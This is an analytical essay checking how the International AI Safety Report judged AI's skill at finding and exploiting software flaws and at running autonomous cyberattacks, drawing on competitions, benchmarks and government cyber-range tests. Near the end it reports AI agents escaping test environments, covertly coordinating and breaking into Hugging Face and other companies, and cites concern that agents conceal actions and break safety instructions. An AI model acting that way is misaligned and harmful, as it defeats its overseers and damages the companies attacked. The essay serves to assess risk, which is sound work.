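| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |

DARPA mistakenly describes the final's 68% as the share of identified vulnerabilities that the teams patched. The teams patched 43 vulnerabilities, which is 68% of all 63 but 80% of the 54 they found.

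The rise from 37% to 86% reflects more than progress in AI models. The finalists had a year to improve their systems, worked on different flaws and had more freedom to manage their own computing. In the semifinal, the organisers had also scored a patch only if the same system had first proved that the flaw existed, a rule they dropped for the final.

The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. The teams had patched 12 of those 25. These finds are better evidence than the 77% that the teams could find real flaws, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many unplanted flaws the programs contained.

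### One system or seven?

The First Key Update states that "one AI system identified 77% of synthetic software vulnerabilities and patched 61%". Both percentages match the teams' combined results under the original total of 70. The main text of the 2026 edition leaves out the patching figure but repeats the mistake of attributing the discovery figure to one system: "One AI system autonomously identified 77% of the vulnerabilities introduced by the competition organisers".

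DARPA's note doesn't give the date of the correction to the total, so Bengio and colleagues may have used the best number available at the time. The mistake about who found the flaws is harder to explain, because DARPA attributes the 54 finds on its results page to "competitors' systems", in the plural.

The analysis by Zhang and colleagues implies that no single system found more than 48 of the 63 flaws, or 76%. In their tests, ordinary fuzzing without a language model found 34 of the flaws and missed 29. The competing systems together found 22 of those 29, but none found more than 16 of them on its own. The other 32 of the teams' 54 finds were therefore flaws that fuzzing also found. At most, a single system could have found all 32 of these and 16 of the harder ones, for a total of 48.

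Team Atlanta earned 79.6 points for proving that flaws existed, at no more than two points per flaw. If only the 63 official flaws counted towards those points, its system found at least 40 of them, or 63%. The best system therefore probably found between 63% and 76% of the flaws, so the published 77% is too high for one system, though perhaps not by much.

A figure for one system would also be hard to interpret, because a low score could mean either that the system was bad at finding flaws or that it had crashed. Much of the difference between the teams came from reliability. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, 219.4. The systems in second and third place had been competitive early but stopped making progress partway through. Zhang and colleagues thought the most likely trigger was Wireshark, whose compiled test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space.

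### A ranking from a different contest

The key points of the 2026 edition, which many readers will see first, contain a more serious mistake. According to them, an AI agent at a leading competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software and ranked "in the top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams". The main text mentions that the organisers had introduced the vulnerabilities, but the key points leave this out. The ranking also can't be from DARPA's final, because only seven teams competed, all with automated systems.

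The ranking matches AI vs. Humans, a capture-the-flag contest held in March 2025 by Palisade Research, an AI risk research group, and Hack The Box, a hacking-practice platform. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that 403 teams registered and the best AI team came 20th, just inside the top 5%. That team solved 19 of the 20 challenges, which is 95% rather than the report's 77%.

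The contest's challenges covered cryptography and reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works without its source code. The contest did not test whether AI could find flaws in widely used software. Contestants could solve every challenge on their own computers, and the organisers aimed for a difficulty at which their own earlier AI agent would solve about half. Only 158 teams solved any challenges, and the best AI team was in the top 13% of those.

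Petrov and Volkov also entered AI agents in Cyber Apocalypse, a larger contest held later that month. The best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th out of 8,129 teams. About two-thirds of the challenges required contestants to interact with another machine, which Palisade's own agents were not built to do. Coming 859th was still a strong result for an automated entrant, but it shows how much a ranking depends on the contest.

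The sentence in the key points therefore seems to combine the score from one competition with the ranking from another. It reads as though an AI agent beat about 95% of mostly human teams at finding vulnerabilities in real software, but neither competition showed that.

### How much of the result came from AI?

The DARPA finalists combined language models with conventional tools, and all seven systems used fuzzing. In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory test, fuzzing alone, with no language model, found 54% of the flaws. The researchers made the task easier by fuzzing only the parts of each program through which a flaw could be reached, and they combined the results of three runs.

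Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The Java programs often needed inputs with complicated structures, which random changes are unlikely to produce. A language model can read the source code, work out what a valid PDF or spreadsheet has to contain and write one that reaches the flaw.

Zhang and colleagues credit language models with finding most of the 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. Three teams used little more than basic fuzzing and language models, and all three found several of these flaws. But 15 of the 22 were in tasks where the organisers had shown the systems which code had changed, so AI helped most when it had a small area to search. This fits the experience of Google's Big Sleep team, which also gave its agent recent code changes as starting points.

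The researchers did not test each system with its language models switched off, so nobody can say exactly how many of the 54 finds depended on AI. They concluded that the challenges mostly rewarded systems that could handle many real programs, and that a reliably engineered system with standard fuzzing and a simple AI patching tool could have finished in the top three.

### The 79% in the January 2025 chart

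According to the caption of the January 2025 edition's chart of AI's progress, OpenAI's o1 detected 79% of the vulnerabilities on the AI Cyber Challenge and the older GPT-4o detected 21%. These figures match the scores on a separate benchmark and are not competition results. *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* (Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2024) built that benchmark from the semifinal's altered version of Nginx. It later became HonestCyberEval, which the 2026 edition uses in its own chart.

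The models had a much easier task than the competitors. Ristea and colleagues gave each model the source files that contained the flaw, the code that would run the model's input and the type of error the input had to cause. They fixed the other planted flaws beforehand to avoid distracting the model. Each model had up to eight attempts and could see the result of each failed one. o1-preview, the version of o1 they tested, triggered 11 of the 14 flaws, and GPT-4o triggered three.

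The paper's text gives lower percentages, about 65% for o1-preview and 18% for GPT-4o, because they are calculated out of 17 flaws. The flaws were numbered up to 17, but three numbers were missing, and the results table lists only 14 flaws. Dividing by 14 gives the chart's 79% and 21%, which are more accurate than the paper's percentages.

The caption's phrase "autonomously detecting" is misleading because the models had been told which files to examine and what kind of error to look for. The score mainly measures whether they could write an input that triggered a flaw. In one failed task, o1-preview correctly identified the vulnerable feature but could not produce the right input. A test of detection alone might have counted that as a success.

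The apparent trend is also fragile. The smaller o1-mini and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each triggered two flaws, one fewer than GPT-4o, but the chart omits them because it shows only the best new model in each month. The test covers 14 flaws in a single program, so each one changes the score by about seven percentage points.

Taken literally, the caption implies that one model found 79% of the flaws in a competition where nearly 40 specialised systems together found 37%.

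### What the errors change

The errors do not undermine the judgement that AI had become useful for finding vulnerabilities. The corrected result for all teams is higher than the published one, and at least one system probably found 40 or more flaws in less than a week without human help. The finalists also found real flaws in software that people use. The urgent repairs of October 2026 are even stronger evidence.

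The errors matter more for judging how quickly AI improved. Someone who compared the 79% in the January 2025 edition with the 77% in the 2026 edition would see no progress, although the teams' combined result in the actual competition had risen from 37% to 86%. HonestCyberEval and the competition final used different tasks, which readers can't tell from the editions' descriptions.

They also affect estimates of what a single attacker could do. An attacker running one finalist's system on the same software should expect it to miss at least 15 of the 63 flaws. But DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, so a well-funded group could run all seven. The teams spent a total of roughly $355,000 on computing and language models during the final. The combined figure is therefore relevant to the risk, as long as readers know that it took seven systems to reach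 it.

The key points should drop the comparison with human teams. DARPA's final had no human entrants, and AI vs. Humans did not involve finding flaws in real software. The sentence therefore wrongly implies that the 2026 edition's view of AI's skill at finding such flaws rests on a comparison with humans.

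## How good did the report judge AI to be at exploiting vulnerabilities?

The International AI Safety Report rated AI's ability to exploit vulnerabilities more highly with each publication. Its example of what AI could do went from "hacking a highly insecure website" in May 2024 to an AI agent placing in the top 5% of a large competition in February 2026. The early judgements fit their evidence well. The later ones rest partly on a contest that its organisers had made easy for AI, although stronger evidence soon appeared.

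No edition rates exploitation separately from discovery, and most of the scores cited reflect both skills.

### How the judgement rose

A diagram in the interim report shows an example attack in which a beginner gives a model some security textbooks and directs it to a website. The model tries one approach after another until something works. The beginner needs little skill, but the website has almost no protection.

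The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 said that AI had shown "low to moderate success" in hacking systems and networks, and that models "still cannot beat human experts". The best score on Cybench, a set of professional-level challenges, had risen from 10% to 17.5%. Several models, some working in pairs, did about as well as people who had around 35 minutes per task. Scores on OpenAI's high-school-level exercises had risen from 20% to 43%, but Gemini 1.5 had shown no progress on Google's exercises.

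Nine months later, the First Key Update stated that AI systems can "compete with top human teams in hacking competitions". It did not name the competitions or mention the earlier, much less favourable comparison with experts.

The key points of the 2026 edition add the top 5% ranking. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report repeated the ranking in the press release but left out the 77% figure that accompanies it in the edition. The main text is more cautious, describing an AI system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one.

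### How scoring works

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver has to find a hidden piece of data, usually a short string of text called the flag. A program checks the answer against the correct string and gives no partial credit. Researchers report the share of challenges that a model solved. This share depends on how many attempts the model gets, since a model that succeeds once in five tries may score much lower if it has only one.

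*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a study by a different group from the one that analysed the DARPA final, used 40 challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. For each challenge, the researchers gave an AI agent a description, some files and, in many cases, a server to break into. The agent entered a command, read the output and chose its next command, up to 15 times.

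One of these challenges is a login page that requires several one-time passwords. Its files expose a username and password, and the program that checks the one-time passwords has a bug. The agent has to notice both problems, get past the login and retrieve the flag.

The researchers also prepared an easier version of each challenge, which leads the agent through a series of smaller questions, such as which file contains the login details. In one run on the login page, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the last, which asked for the flag.

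### What the 11 minutes mean

Cybench measured each challenge's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. These times are a more objective measure than the points that organisers assign before a contest, though the paper warned that times from different competitions are hard to compare.

The fastest team's time on a challenge was a good predictor of whether the models would solve it. Without the smaller questions to guide them, the eight models together solved 73% of the challenges with times of 11 minutes or less, and none of those with longer times. In January 2025, Bengio cited this result as evidence that models struggled to reach insights that take experts longer.

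The models solved harder challenges with guidance. Given the smaller questions, GPT-4o solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team 52 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three attempts and a more flexible way of entering commands, solved one that had taken just over two hours. A person who knows what to look for could give similar hints, so the 11-minute limit applied to AI working alone, not to an attacker working with AI.

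The rise from 10% to 17.5% amounts to only three more challenges, as Claude 3 Opus solved four of the 40 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven. Bengio wrote that newer models performed better, citing GPT-4o and o1-preview as examples. On complete challenges, o1-preview only matched the older Claude 3 Opus, but it had the highest average on the smaller questions, at 46.8%.

The 35-minute figure is consistent with the 11-minute limit because the two measure different things. The 35-minute figure comes from comparing the models' overall results with those of people who had a fixed amount of time, while the 11-minute limit is the fastest team's time on the hardest challenge that any model solved. The January 2025 edition does not describe the tasks behind the 35-minute figure or how skilled the people were.

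### The contest behind the top 5%

AI vs. Humans, the contest behind the 2026 edition's ranking, was a pilot event, though the edition calls it a "premier" competition and the press release calls it "major". Petrov and Volkov say they chose offline puzzles to make it as easy as possible for AI teams to take part.

The ranking mostly measured speed. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the organisers ranked teams with equal scores by how quickly they finished. Those four agents came 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd out of 403 registered teams, so the same score put one agent in the top 5% and another only in the top 9%.

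CAI, whose developers had spent about 500 hours on its design, finished 20th. It competed for only three of the 48 hours, according to *CAI* (2025). Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made programming agent, finished 21st. Palisade Research had adapted it only by giving it instructions for this kind of contest.

The AI teams kept pace with the best human teams, which included players with years of experience in international contests. These players said they were fast because they knew the standard techniques for such puzzles. The contest therefore supports the statement that AI can compete with top human teams, but only for familiar types of puzzle that the organisers had chosen to suit AI.

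The Cyber Apocalypse contest later that month was a harder test. The agent CAI came 859th, and Palisade's Claude Code agent solved only five challenges and came 2,496th.

Petrov and Volkov used these results to estimate that AI had a time horizon of about one hour, meaning it had a 50% chance of solving a challenge that takes a typical person that long. This figure is not directly comparable to the 11 minutes from 2024, because the hour is a median participant's time, from opening the challenge to submitting the flag, while the 11 minutes is the fastest team's time. A challenge that takes the fastest team 11 minutes could easily take a median participant an hour, so the two figures don't show that AI improved.

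Better evidence for the comparison with top teams appeared three weeks after the First Key Update. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in elite competitions, including one of the hardest of the year. GPT-5 finished 25th in that contest, ahead of 93% of the human entrants, and the teams directly above and below it ranked third and seventh in the world. The contest had not been adapted to AI's strengths, so the result supports the October judgement more strongly than some of the evidence originally behind it.

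### Known flaws in real web applications

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), another source for the later judgements, used real software because puzzles are an imperfect substitute for it. Its test had 40 publicly known flaws in free, open-source web applications, each with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. The researchers ran the applications on isolated machines.

An agent succeeded if it achieved any of eight goals, such as making the site stop responding, reading a protected database or logging in as the administrator. A program on the target machine checked for each of these. The agent received the published description of the flaw in one version of the test and had to find a flaw by itself in the other. The researchers tried three agent designs, all based on GPT-4o, with up to 30 steps per attempt and five attempts per flaw.

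According to the results section, the best agents succeeded on 13% of the applications without a description and 25% with one, but the introduction gives 13% as the best result with a description. The lower figure is probably right. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the original results as 10% without a description and 12.5% with one, and reports that a later audit found two errors in the scoring program.

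One error was that the program looked for a certain command in the database's log but didn't check whether the database had carried it out. The other affected the goal of making the website contact a forbidden server. An agent could pass by contacting the server directly, without attacking the website. Fan and colleagues found a further problem in the tasks based on WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The scoring program sometimes recorded the site's initial state too early and then counted WordPress's own set-up work as a successful attack.

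The successes also varied in what they showed. One agent design relied heavily on sqlmap, a standard tool that automates attacks on databases. Another agent had a description of one flaw but broke in through an easier one in the login form. That would still be useful to a real attacker, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent could exploit the flaw in the description.

Even by the higher figures, GPT-4o failed on most of these applications. CVE-Bench was therefore evidence that AI could exploit some serious flaws in real software, but not that it could match experts.

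### Why scores can be too high or too low

Both full editions warn that test scores can overstate or understate what AI can do. The Cybench paper describes a case where training data may have inflated a score. On another benchmark, built from a yearly student competition, a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 final but scored zero on the 2023 final, which took place after the model's training data ended.

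The Cybench researchers tried to avoid this by choosing recent challenges, and nearly half dated from after the training data of most of their models. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ran to April 2024, and they could not determine how much this had helped it. The January 2025 edition reported a small rise whose upper end was this model's 17.5%, so some of the rise may have come from memory.

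Petrov and Volkov collected examples of the opposite error, in which scores were too low because testers had failed to get the best out of a model, a problem known as weak elicitation. Researchers at Meta had reported a 5% success rate on one type of memory flaw, and Google's Project Zero raised it to 100% with straightforward changes to the agent. Another team raised GPT-4o's score on a set of high-school-level challenges from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work.

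These differences are very large, and Cybench's set-up left similar room for improvement. Its agent could see only its three most recent steps, and most models had a single attempt. Two models also sometimes refused to take part on ethical grounds.

Fan and colleagues showed more recently how much the set-up can matter. Without changing the model, they let an agent study its failed attempts and rewrite its own instructions and working notes before trying again. On the corrected CVE-Bench without descriptions, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 rose from 20% to 37.5%, with up to 16 attempts in both cases.

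Scores that count only fully solved challenges can also understate ability. On Cybench, o1-preview solved 10% of the challenges but answered almost half of the smaller questions within them.

These errors do not simply cancel out, because training data inflates scores most on old, public challenges, while weak elicitation lowers them most for new models that few people have learned to use well. In 2024 and 2025 the documented underestimates were much larger than the known overestimates from training data, which suggests that statements like "cannot beat human experts" were the riskier kind. Neither edition lists faulty scoring, the separate problem in CVE-Bench, among its reasons for caution.

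### Current scores

Cybench is now too easy for the most capable AI. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges Anthropic uses at the first attempt. Anthropic leaves out five of the benchmark's 40 challenges, but that makes little difference to a rise this large. A limit of 11 minutes no longer applies to such a model.

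High scores on the old tests no longer separate the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), says that no public test was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic released it, and describes two new tests.

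ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs on web pages. The AI model receives the faulty version and the patch, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It earns credit in steps, starting with reaching the faulty code, then causing a crash, and going up to taking full control of V8. Older tests often stopped at the crash, which shows that a flaw exists but not that an attacker could do harm with it. Epoch AI notes that V8's normal defences stay on.

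ExploitGym tests models on 898 known flaws in widely used open-source software, including V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. The model has two hours to write an exploit that gives it unauthorised access to the target and retrieves a flag. A second model checks that it used the intended flaw. *ExploitGym* reports its main results for targets with some defences switched off, but it also found that the best models had some success with common defences on.

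| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 17.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024) | 100% (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) |
| CVE-Bench, no description | 10% (GPT-4o, 2025, five attempts) | 90% (GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026, one attempt) |
| ExploitBench | 21 of 41 flaws fully exploited (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) | 100% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ExploitGym | 17.5%, or 157 flaws (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) | 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

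The CVE-Bench figure of 90% comes from OpenAI, which used 34 of the 40 tasks and the original, uncorrected version of the test. It may therefore be somewhat too high, though the scoring errors are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

Mythos Preview scored 17.5% on ExploitGym, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Cybench, but the ExploitGym tasks were far harder. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, exploited 15 of the 898 flaws, and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. On ExploitBench, no other model in Anthropic's comparison took full control even once under the standard set-up. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the researchers who created ExploitBench checked those results.

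The scores for GPT-6 Astra are OpenAI's own, as reported in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 39% on ExploitBench flaws from June to August 2026, compared with 100% on older ones. It may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, 39% is a better guide to how it would do against a flaw that has just become public. OpenAI measured these scores without the safeguards it applies to the public version, so they show what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it.

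Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found similar strength. The model averaged 100% on challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on challenges in avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

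## Did the report think AI could carry out a whole attack without people?

From May 2024 to February 2026, the International AI Safety Report held that AI could not complete a cyberattack from start to finish on its own. This was its most cautious judgement about hacking, and test results supported it until early 2026. In April 2026, however, an AI model completed a simulated attack on an entire company network. In July, AI agents under test broke into a real company's systems. By December, two models had succeeded in every completed attempt against a better-protected simulated network. The judgement now holds only for well-defended targets.

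### What the writers claimed

The interim report attributed AI's failure at longer attacks to poor planning. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that no published system had autonomously carried out a real-world intrusion. This claim didn't cover systems that a government or criminal group kept secret, or intrusions carried out in laboratories. He also listed studies of whole attack chains among the missing evidence, so the claim rested partly on a shortage of tests.

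The First Key Update, in October 2025, still found "significant weaknesses" and considered people working with AI the main near-term threat.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues made three distinct claims: that AI systems "cannot yet execute" cyberattacks autonomously, that they cannot *reliably* complete long attacks with many stages, and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. One complete run in a laboratory would be enough to disprove the first claim. Disproving the second would take repeated success, and the third would hold until someone reported a real incident.

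The question matters because the number of people in a group limits how many attacks it can run. If AI needed no supervision, the same group could attack far more targets at once.

### Why long attacks are hard to finish

An AI system can do very well on single hacking challenges and still almost never finish a long attack, because each step depends on the steps before it. In the hospital example, an attacker who gets into the web server but cannot reach the machine with the patient records has no records to steal. Suppose an AI system succeeds at each step 90% of the time and a single failure ends the attack. Its chance of completing a ten-step attack is about 35%. With 32 steps, the length of one British government test, the chance is about 3%.

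The ability to recover from errors changes these figures most. The table holds the success rate at 90% and varies only what happens after a failure.

| After a failed step | Ten steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The attack ends | 35% | 3% |
| A person can rescue one failed step per attack | 74% | 16% |
| The system gets one more try at every step | 90% | 72% |

A person who steps in once doubles an AI system's chance of finishing a ten-step attack. This helps explain why the International AI Safety Report treated people working with AI as a greater concern than AI alone. A system that notices its own mistakes and tries again is even more likely to finish the attack, without human help.

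In real attacks, some steps are much harder than others, and a failed attempt may crash the target or alert its owners. A system that doesn't understand why it failed will probably fail the same way again, so a second try is often less likely to succeed than it is in the table.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems failed to complete long attacks because they executed irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and could not recover from simple errors without human help. In the hospital, an AI agent might spend hours on a printer that is no use to the attack, forget which machines it already controls, or give up after mistyping a file name. One of the four references for these failures dates from 2023, which is very old for a statement about what AI cannot yet do. Another reference is newer and measured the failures in detail.

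### The same model with better software

That newer study, *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), examined whether language models could do the work of red teams, which attack an organisation's network with its permission to find weak points. It focused on networks with many machines, where an attacker has to go through one computer to reach the next. Five of the six researchers were at Carnegie Mellon University and one was at Anthropic.

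The researchers built 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. An algorithm generated 30 to resemble real networks. They designed the other ten by hand, basing some on reports of real attacks. One imitates the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax, in which attackers broke into two web servers and then took data from 48 databases. The goal was to copy out important files in ten of the 40 networks and to gain full control of important machines in the rest. An attack counted as a success if it reached at least one of these files or machines.

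The researchers first tried existing AI hacking tools on ten of the networks, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all the attacks failed. CAI, the agent that came 20th in the AI vs. Humans contest, was among the tools that failed, so a good score on separate puzzles did not mean an agent could attack a network. The best performer was a simple set-up in which Sonnet 4 issued its own commands, following instructions the researchers wrote with an expert. It succeeded in three of the 40 networks.

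One reason visible in the logs is that 47–90% of this set-up's commands, depending on the model and the network, had nothing to do with reaching the goal. When it did attempt something useful, it got the commands wrong in 6–41% of cases. Another tool tried to hide its tracks on the attacker's own computer. CAI found some web servers, tried three unrelated exploits and stopped. The models also had to work from a growing record of everything they had seen. In one run, the record of 108 commands included more than 30,000 characters of file locations from a single command. The researchers thought such clutter probably made it hard for a model to stick to a plan.

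Singer and colleagues then built Incalmo, in which the language model chooses among five broad tasks instead of typing commands: scanning the network, moving to another machine, gaining more privileges on a machine, searching for information and copying data out. Programs that contain no language model carry out each task. Other programs keep an up-to-date record of what the attacker has found and controls, and work out which machines it could reach next.

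With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees. In the network modelled on Equifax, the first server the model broke into was a dead end, so it moved on to the other one. Earlier tools had lacked this ability to recover. Even Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, succeeded in most networks. But when the researchers let language models carry out the individual tasks as well, the results were poor.

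Since Sonnet 4 was the model in both cases, the rise from three networks to 37 came from the software around it. This suggests that by 2025 the main weakness was carrying out steps and keeping track of results, more than planning, which the interim report had identified as the problem. However, the program that worked out possible routes also took over part of the planning, so some of the improvement may have come from that.

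The networks were easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, and Incalmo used only known vulnerabilities, for which it had a library of ready-made exploits. The figure of 37 counts the networks in which Incalmo reached something important. The researchers measured separately how often a single run succeeded.

Bengio and colleagues cite this study twice, once for the failures and once as a demonstration that AI can "independently probe computer networks for security weaknesses" in the laboratory. They cite it under an earlier title, so they may have worked from a version with different figures. "Probe" is much too weak for the results in the later version, where the system took control of machines and copied out data. The statement that AI "cannot yet execute" attacks autonomously needed a qualification, because AI combined with suitable conventional software could already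 do so in the laboratory, against undefended networks with known flaws.

A later commercial test found a similar effect. The consulting firm Booz Allen set nine American and nine Chinese models to break into a corporate network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the intrusion unaided, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The firm then gave the 15th-placed model an attack harness, software that helps a model carry out an attack, and that model matched Mythos. A judgement about what models can do alone may therefore be a poor guide to what an attacker can do with them and some extra software.

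### The espionage campaign of November 2025

The hardest case for the 2026 edition was a real espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had used Anthropic's models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. In the title of its report, Anthropic described the campaign as the first reported case of AI-orchestrated cyber espionage.

Bengio and colleagues call the case "semi-autonomous" and therefore consider it consistent with their claim. People took part only at "critical decision points". The edition doesn't specify what those decisions were or how Anthropic measured effort. According to the edition, people who work with AI on cyber operations usually set the strategy, divide a complex operation into manageable parts, and step in when the AI makes an error or produces something unsafe.

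The classification is reasonable. If an attack would stall unless people made a few of the decisions, the AI has not carried it out alone, however much of the work it did.

But the case weakens the idea that human involvement keeps attacks rare. If people's time is the limiting factor, the same number of people can run five times as many intrusions when AI does 80% of the work, and ten times as many when it does 90%. Much of the increase in scale that the report associated with full automation could therefore arrive while people are still making the important decisions.

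### Simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out attacks on their own, using simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. Another, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system.

In early 2026, these tests still supported the report's conclusion. On the company network, GPT-4o, released in 2024, averaged 1.7 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the report's second edition, averaged 9.8 with the same amount of computing. The best single run reached step 22. Giving models ten times as much computing improved their results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Using the extra computing required no particular skill from the person running the models.

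The statement that AI "cannot yet" carry out a whole attack was out of date about two months after publication. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

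These results are consistent with how a small gain on each step can double the number of completed attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish 3 attempts in 10, and at about 98% to finish 6 in 10. The report's more careful wording, that AI could not *reliably* execute long attacks, was still defensible at this point, because the best model failed 4 times in 10 against a network with weak defences.

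The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed attempts |
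| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 attempts |

An unrelated infrastructure problem ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt early, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No person helped the models in any of these runs.

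Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of about 78% would do the same one time in twenty. But even 78% would be reliable enough for an attacker who can afford $50 for another attempt.

The conditions favoured the models in other ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

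GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that scores on separate skills reveal little about whole attacks. In Irregular's evaluation, Sol averaged 94% on individual challenges in simulated network attacks, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On Zero Energy, Sol failed every time, while Astra succeeded in every run it completed. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but a small gap on individual challenges can be expected to widen when many steps must all succeed.

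### The agents that reached outside systems

The remaining claim, that nobody had reported an autonomous attack in the real world, went out of date in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. It also reported that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and cooperating covertly before the attack on Hugging Face.

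The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, made the Hugging Face breach the subject of its first thematic brief. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio listed three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He wrote that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

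The panel's immediate explanation was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but refused to take the uncertainty as reassurance.

AI agents attacked a real company without people directing them, and their developers had not wanted the attack. For judging autonomy, what the agents were able to do matters more than what they were trying to achieve. The 2026 edition's statement that no such attack was known is therefore out of date.

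But the incident differs from the attacks the edition covered, in which criminals or states might hand an operation over to AI. Here, the agents began inside a well-funded developer's test environment, and no criminal chose the target. The breach shows that agents can attack a real company without being told to. It is weaker evidence of how well they would do against a target an attacker had chosen in advance, because agents with no fixed target can go wherever the defences are poor.

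### What still stands

By late 2026, the unqualified claim that AI cannot carry out a cyberattack autonomously was false. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute write in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* that current models "can autonomously execute increasingly complex attack chains" and that this ability is advancing quickly.

The judgement is better supported for hardened targets, meaning systems whose owners have closed off the usual ways in. GPT-6 Astra failed against such targets in Irregular's evaluation. That is compatible with its success on Zero Energy, because a network can have stronger controls than a weak one and still be far from fully hardened.

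OpenAI was less sure of AI's limits. Its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical", includes models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one category lower. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. It added that GPT-6 Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

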